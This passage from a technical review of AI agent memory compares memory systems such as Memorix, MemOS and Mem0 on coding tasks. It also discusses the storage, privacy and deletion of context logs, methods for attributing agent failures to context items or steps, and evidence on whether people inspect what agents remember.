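Zhang and colleagues tested Memorix on 99 coding tasks from 12 projects. Each memory system received records of 300 earlier tasks. OpenViking stores memory as files, MemOS as a graph and Mem0 as embeddings, and all three search for material during each task. Every test used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The costs include building the memory, spread over the 99 tasks.

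| Memory | Tasks solved (%) | Cost per task | Time to build (hours) | Storage (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | $0.09 | – | – |
| Mem0 | 50.5 | $0.50 | 27.2 | 1.06 |
| OpenViking | 57.6 | $0.88 | 8.4 | 0.73 |
| MemOS | 59.6 | $9.94 | 84.5 | 11.8 |
| Memorix | 64.6 | $0.10 | 2.2 | 0.53 |

Memorix solved 64 tasks, and MemOS, the best of the systems that search during the task, solved 59. This lead came entirely from the mathematics library SymPy, where Memorix solved 57.7% of the tasks and the other three memory systems solved 31% to 35%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 26 tasks, in which case Memorix would have solved six or seven more SymPy tasks than MemOS and one or two fewer of all the others. The two tied on the web framework Django, and MemOS did better on the charting library Matplotlib, where it solved 83.3% of the tasks and Memorix solved 75.0%.

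The five-task lead could be due to chance or to something peculiar to SymPy, because the test used only one model and no repeated runs. The 20-point gain over the agent with no memory is more convincing, especially since all four memory systems did better than that agent.

The savings are also clearer than the gain in accuracy. Building the memory cost $1.66 with Memorix, $39 with Mem0 and $973 with MemOS, while doing the tasks cost a similar amount with each. The difference in cost per task would shrink if more tasks shared the same memory.

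The experiment compared how many tasks the agents solved, so these figures don't measure the value of the record itself. A precomputed folder without identifiers or history might have worked just as well.

### Does the project determine what an agent should read?

Memorix depends on the premise that a project largely determines what its agents need, whatever their current task. This is plausible for coding, because a project's rules, library versions and record of earlier work change little between tasks. Choosing documents by version also avoids the wrong-version errors described earlier.

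Zhang and colleagues also found that searching anew for every task gives inconsistent results. They examined 19 pieces of history relevant to 48 tasks. Even with MemOS, the most consistent system, only 79% of the pieces turned up in the first search for every task that needed them, compared with 58% for Mem0. Between 8% and 27% of the tasks needed at least one more search, and for some the material never turned up.

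This shows a weakness in search but doesn't prove the premise. The benchmark also favours the premise, because its creators chose the 99 tasks for their links to earlier ones, whereas a project's next bug may have nothing to do with the last 300. Two systems that search during the task did better than Memorix on Matplotlib, where some tasks may have needed material that the fixed selection lacked or made harder to find.

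Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the approach works poorly when the material an agent needs keeps changing, as in open-ended searches across many projects. The agent can still search the whole store, but it then loses the advantage of a fixed selection. Someone also has to choose the right selection, and two may look equally suitable. The researchers argue that a wrong choice is at least easy to see and correct afterwards.

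A fixed selection suits only part of what a purchasing agent needs. Finance's general rules belong in it because they apply to every order. Contract status, such as whether Halden has signed, varies by vendor and can change within the hour. The agent should look it up each time, and the program should add the answer to the call's record.

### Storage, privacy, deletion and secrets

The simplest way to log every call is to save the full prompt each time, but an agent resends its growing history with every call. If each of *n* calls adds *a* tokens, full copies take up

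$$a+2a+\cdots+na=\frac{a\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens, while saving each new piece once takes *an*. For 50 calls that add 2,000 tokens each, this is 2.55 million tokens compared with 100,000, or roughly 10 megabytes compared with 0.4. Storing each item once under its hash, and saving only a list of hashes for each call, therefore removes most of the storage problem without losing any text.

Privacy is a harder problem. A context record combines information that a company may normally keep apart, such as a finance decision, a private calendar and a user's offhand remarks. In the earlier example of an employee seeing an immigration lawyer, the scheduling agent may tell no one about the appointment, but every developer with access to its log can see it. If the company stores the text separately, as OpenTelemetry recommends, it can give developers the timings and identifiers but restrict who can read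 the text.

Deletion requests conflict with a log that never changes. If Priya asks the company to delete her remark, removing the current note is not enough, because the remark may also be in older versions, saved prompts, summaries, search indexes and backups. In Memorix, deleting a file hides it from the current folder but keeps its contents so people can still restore earlier selections. Zhang and colleagues leave permanent removal to an explicit decision by the user. TEPA's archive of revoked facts would raise the same problem.

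A company can erase the text and keep the rest of the record, including the hash. The record still shows that an item was present, but nobody can rebuild the prompt. A hash can also reveal a short text, because someone who suspects that it was "approved" or "rejected" can hash both words and compare. Encrypting each person's items with a separate key is safer, because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. A summary that an agent saved under somebody else's key would still be readable, so the company also needs links from each memory to anything agents derived from it.

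Passwords and access keys need stricter treatment than other private data, because a person who finds one in a log can use it. If an agent opens a settings file that contains the key to the payment system, the program would copy the key into the log with the rest of the tool's result. The program should replace the key with a label such as "payment key, version 3" before saving anything. A filter can miss a key in an unusual format, so it is safest for the payment tool to hold the key and never pass it to the model. If a key does reach the log, the company should cancel it and issue a new one, since deleting the entry won't help if someone has already copied it.

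## Does inspecting the context help people find and repair failures?

A context record can show that the old note about finance approvals was in the prompt when the purchasing agent ordered Priya's brochures, but not that the note caused the order. The agent might have overlooked the signing condition even without the note, in which case deleting the note would leave the real fault in place.

### Testing whether an item caused the result

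To find out, a developer can use the removal test described earlier, running the call repeatedly with and without the note. Suppose the agent places the order in 16 of 20 runs with the note and 3 of 20 without it. The estimated effect is

$$\frac{16}{20}-\frac{3}{20}=0.65$$

With so few runs, the true effect could be anywhere from about 41 to 89 percentage points, but the note almost certainly matters. The three orders placed without it suggest that the agent has another fault.

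Repeating the original context is essential because agents often recover by luck. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restored failed runs to a random step, repeated the agent's own action and let the agent continue. The agents then succeeded 27.7% of the time without any correction.

A cheaper test compares probabilities instead of generating new responses. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual score for an item *cᵢ* in a context *C*, where *Y* is the model's original response:

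$$s_i=\log p(Y\mid C)-\log p(Y\mid C\setminus c_i)$$

If removing the note lowers the probability of the response from 0.80 to 0.15, the score is about 1.67. A score of zero means removing the note made no difference. However, *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that models available only through a company's interface usually don't provide the necessary probabilities, so developers have to rerun the call.

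### When two items have the same effect

Suppose the agent has both the old note (A) and a summary saying that Priya wants orders placed as soon as finance agrees (B).

| Items in the context | Runs in which the agent places the order (%) |
|---|---|
| A and B | 80 |
| A only | 80 |
| B only | 80 |
| Neither | 15 |

Removing either item alone changes nothing, so the test appears to clear both. Removing both lowers the rate by 65 points.

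The *Shapley value*, from game theory, deals with this by averaging an item's effect over every order in which the items could be added. A adds 65 points if it is added before B and nothing if added after, so its value is 32.5. B has the same value. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports that removing one item at a time is reasonable when computing power is limited, but that averaging is more robust.

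The average can hide whether a developer needs to remove one item or both, though. If the agent placed extra orders only when A and B were both present, each would still have a value of 32.5, but removing either would fix the fault. In the case shown in the table, the developer has to remove both. Looking at the results for each combination is therefore worthwhile, at least for the few items under suspicion. Testing every combination of 40 items would take more than a trillion comparisons.

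Repetition also causes problems in practice. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined questions about documents that stated the relevant fact more than once. For 41% to 56% of these questions, hiding one passage made it look unnecessary, but hiding every copy of the fact changed the answer. Agent memory probably has the same problem when it keeps an original message, a fact extracted from it and a summary.

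In *DAAF*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similar interactions in a customer-service agent. They prepared replacements for five parts of the system, including its instructions and policy text, and tested each one alone and in combination with others. Testing them alone detected only 59 of the 515 cases in which a replacement had some effect. They ran each combination only twice, so some of the 515 effects may be due to chance.

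### How accurate are attribution methods?

*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removal methods could identify which claims a model had taken from its sources. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen claim taken from the sources above a randomly chosen claim that wasn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, and removing the whole context scored between 0.619 and 0.751. ContextCite, which removes random combinations of passages to estimate each passage's effect, scored 0.507 on the one model reported, which is no better than guessing, even with 64 combinations per claim.

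This is probably because a model can often produce the same answer from another passage or from its training. Removing a passage therefore shows whether the model needed it, but not whether the answer came from it. That makes the test poor for checking citations but still useful for repairs, where the developer wants to know what will happen without the passage.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents a faster way to estimate the effect of removing each item, with a guaranteed limit on the error. The number of model calls depends on the accuracy required rather than the number of items. The guarantee relies on an assumption about the model's stability. Even perfect estimates would miss the two notes in Priya's case because they measure the effect of removing one item at a time.

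### Finding the mistake in a long log

An agent may make dozens of calls before it fails, so the developer also has to find the call that went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) framed this as a research problem in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs. They defined the *decisive error* as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would make the run succeed. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling these errors, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automatic methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

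*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has since reached 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 52.7% in identifying the step, on the same benchmark. It maps which steps use information from earlier ones, then traces a mistake through the log. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of popular films, another overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings, and a later step repeated the wrong count. *DeFA* correctly identified the comparison as the source of the error. This was a use failure because the film was in the retrieved table.

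DeFA correctly identified the step containing the error in 80.3% of cases on Who&When Pro, where researchers had inserted the errors. But the same model scored 69.7% when simply given the whole log, compared with 17.9% on the original benchmark, so the inserted errors seem much easier to find.

Natural errors are hard to locate partly because their consequences are more noticeable than the errors themselves. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that clicked the wrong link and then spent many steps trying and failing to recover.

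In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 220 failures to test whether a record of what each agent received helps with diagnosis. They gave a diagnosing model different parts of the log, along with the right answer to the original task. "System details" here include the agents' roles, prompts and tools.

| What the diagnosing model received | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
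|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs | 54 | 17 |
| Outputs and system details | 56 | 19 |
| Outputs and inputs | 57 | 23 |
| Outputs, inputs and system details | 66 | 30 |
| All of these, plus the ability to rerun steps | 67 | 33 |

Giving the model the inputs as well as the outputs and system details raised step accuracy from 19% to 30%. This is good evidence that context records contain useful information, but the model still chose the wrong step most of the time. Rerunning steps added only three points.

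Faults in retrieved material are also hard to trace. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) inserted known faults, including outdated evidence, into an agent's searches and let the agent continue. When the fault was in the second or third search, neither a judging model nor a test that repaired one search at a time identified the faulty search more than 48% of the time. Both methods had access to the correct final answer, which a developer often would not have.

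High scores can be misleading, too. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on some sets of customer-service failures, where the labels put the error at the point the agent gave up. When the researchers replayed 596 failures, only 11.1% had a step that made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early. An agent that gives up because it never looks for Thursday's decision may leave no obviously wrong action in the log.

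### From diagnosis to repair

ReplayRCA avoids this problem by scoring repairs instead of labels. A model reads a failed run from a simulated online shop and replaces one action. The original agent then continues from that point five times. The score is the agent's success rate after the replacement minus its success rate when it repeats the original action.

In one run, the agent's message to a customer about compensation was missing or incomplete. When Grok 4.7 replaced the email, the agent succeeded in all five runs, compared with one in five when it repeated its own email. This gave Grok's change a score of 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier. Its diagnosis was plausible, but success fell from three runs in five to zero.

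Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest average of 13 models, at 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Many of the useful replacements made the agent read a document or record it had skipped, and these replacements raised success by about 41 points on average. To find such a repair, the reader has to notice what is missing from the context.

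Explaining a failure afterwards can also be easier than preventing it. GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs scored 45.2 points when it was given the whole run and told that the run had failed, but 30.6 when it monitored the same runs live. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference.

DAAF compared reading a log with learning from controlled changes. On 83 failed customer-service tasks, simply rerunning the agent fixed 12%. A model that read the log and chose from five prepared replacements fixed 36% but broke 19% of the tasks that had originally succeeded. DAAF, which had learned the replacements' effects from 5,280 earlier runs, fixed 63% and broke 3%.

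Reading the log helped, but evidence from experiments helped much more. The comparison overstates how well both methods work because somebody had already written the possible repairs, whereas a developer investigating Priya's order would have to devise the right one.

### Do people look at what an agent remembers?

The repair experiments used models to inspect the logs. There is much less evidence about whether inspection helps people.

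*Memory Sandbox* (2023) is an early interface that lets a user see an agent's memories, edit or delete them, combine them into summaries, and share them between conversations. The user can also hide a memory without deleting it, then ask the same question again a few times to test whether the memory affects the answer.

People have to know that a system keeps memories before they can inspect or repair them. In *Ghost of the past* (2024), 28 of 40 users did not know that the system was using memory, and 30 had not noticed the notification when it added a memory. All 40 wanted to be able to add, edit or delete memories. Products have made memory more visible since then, so a smaller share of users may be unaware of it today.

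Users had not asked ChatGPT to save most of the memories in two later datasets. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memories donated by ChatGPT users and found an explicit request for only 4%. They searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some requests. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates.

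Dash and colleagues also found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. Some of the other 16% could be reasonable inferences, but that share is large enough to make checking worthwhile. The study did not measure how often users checked or corrected the memories.

Even a correct memory page does not show everything that enters a prompt, because ChatGPT can also draw on past chats. An outside check would have to compare the page with the full prompts, and there is little evidence of that kind.

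There is little controlled evidence that inspecting the context helps people repair agents. A useful experiment would give two groups of developers the same failures, show one group only the agents' outputs and the other the full context records, and compare how many faults each group fixed and how long it took. The results from models that diagnose failures suggest that the records would help, but people may benefit more or less than models do.

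### Why audit and rollback fail together

*Audit* means finding out how a stored item affected an agent's behaviour, and *rollback* means undoing the item and its effects. Ding and colleagues found that research concentrates on storing and retrieving information rather than governing or recovering it. They called rollback "the rarest capability".

Both depend on provenance. In the earlier example, a background program drops Halden's condition while merging notes into a list of approved vendors. If the program did not record which notes it used, a developer can't explain why Halden is on the list or find the other entries that came from those notes. Correcting Halden's entry may then leave copies of the mistake elsewhere.

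A search might find an old remark that resembles the entry, but resemblance doesn't prove that the entry came from it. The developer could restore the whole store from a backup, but that would also erase every correct memory written since. Restoring the memory would not cancel the brochures either.

Ding and colleagues propose AOEP-v0, a test that scores how well a system changes and recovers its stored information instead of how well it answers questions. The test would detect when a system deletes a note but leaves a summary of it behind, a failure that an ordinary recall test could easily miss.

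### Objections to showing people the context

**Run records are too long to read after every task.** The failed runs in ReplayRCA averaged 66 steps and about 14,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 words. People can wait to inspect the records until something goes wrong, then search them for a particular vendor or decision.

Automatically choosing which runs to inspect is harder. Naagarajan and Streif built a monitor that compares a run with successful ones. If 5% of runs failed and the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of the successful ones, only a quarter of its alerts would be for real failures. If 1% failed, that share would fall to 6%. They recommend using the monitor to rank runs for human review, not to replace it.

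**Seeing the memory may create false confidence.** *What should AI forget?* (2026) cites research in which users rated a chatbot with memory higher when they could see the memory and lower when they couldn't. Higher ratings don't mean the users had found any errors. Labelling items "included" instead of "used", and listing the stores the program did not search, would at least make the limits of the record clearer.

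**Inspection exposes private data.** Dash and colleagues estimated that 28% of the memories contained personal data and that 35% of the participants had health information stored. Another model classified the memories, and it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. A program could reduce the exposure by running removal tests automatically and showing a developer only the items that changed the result. The developer would see the old note about finance approvals without reading everything else the agent remembers about Priya.
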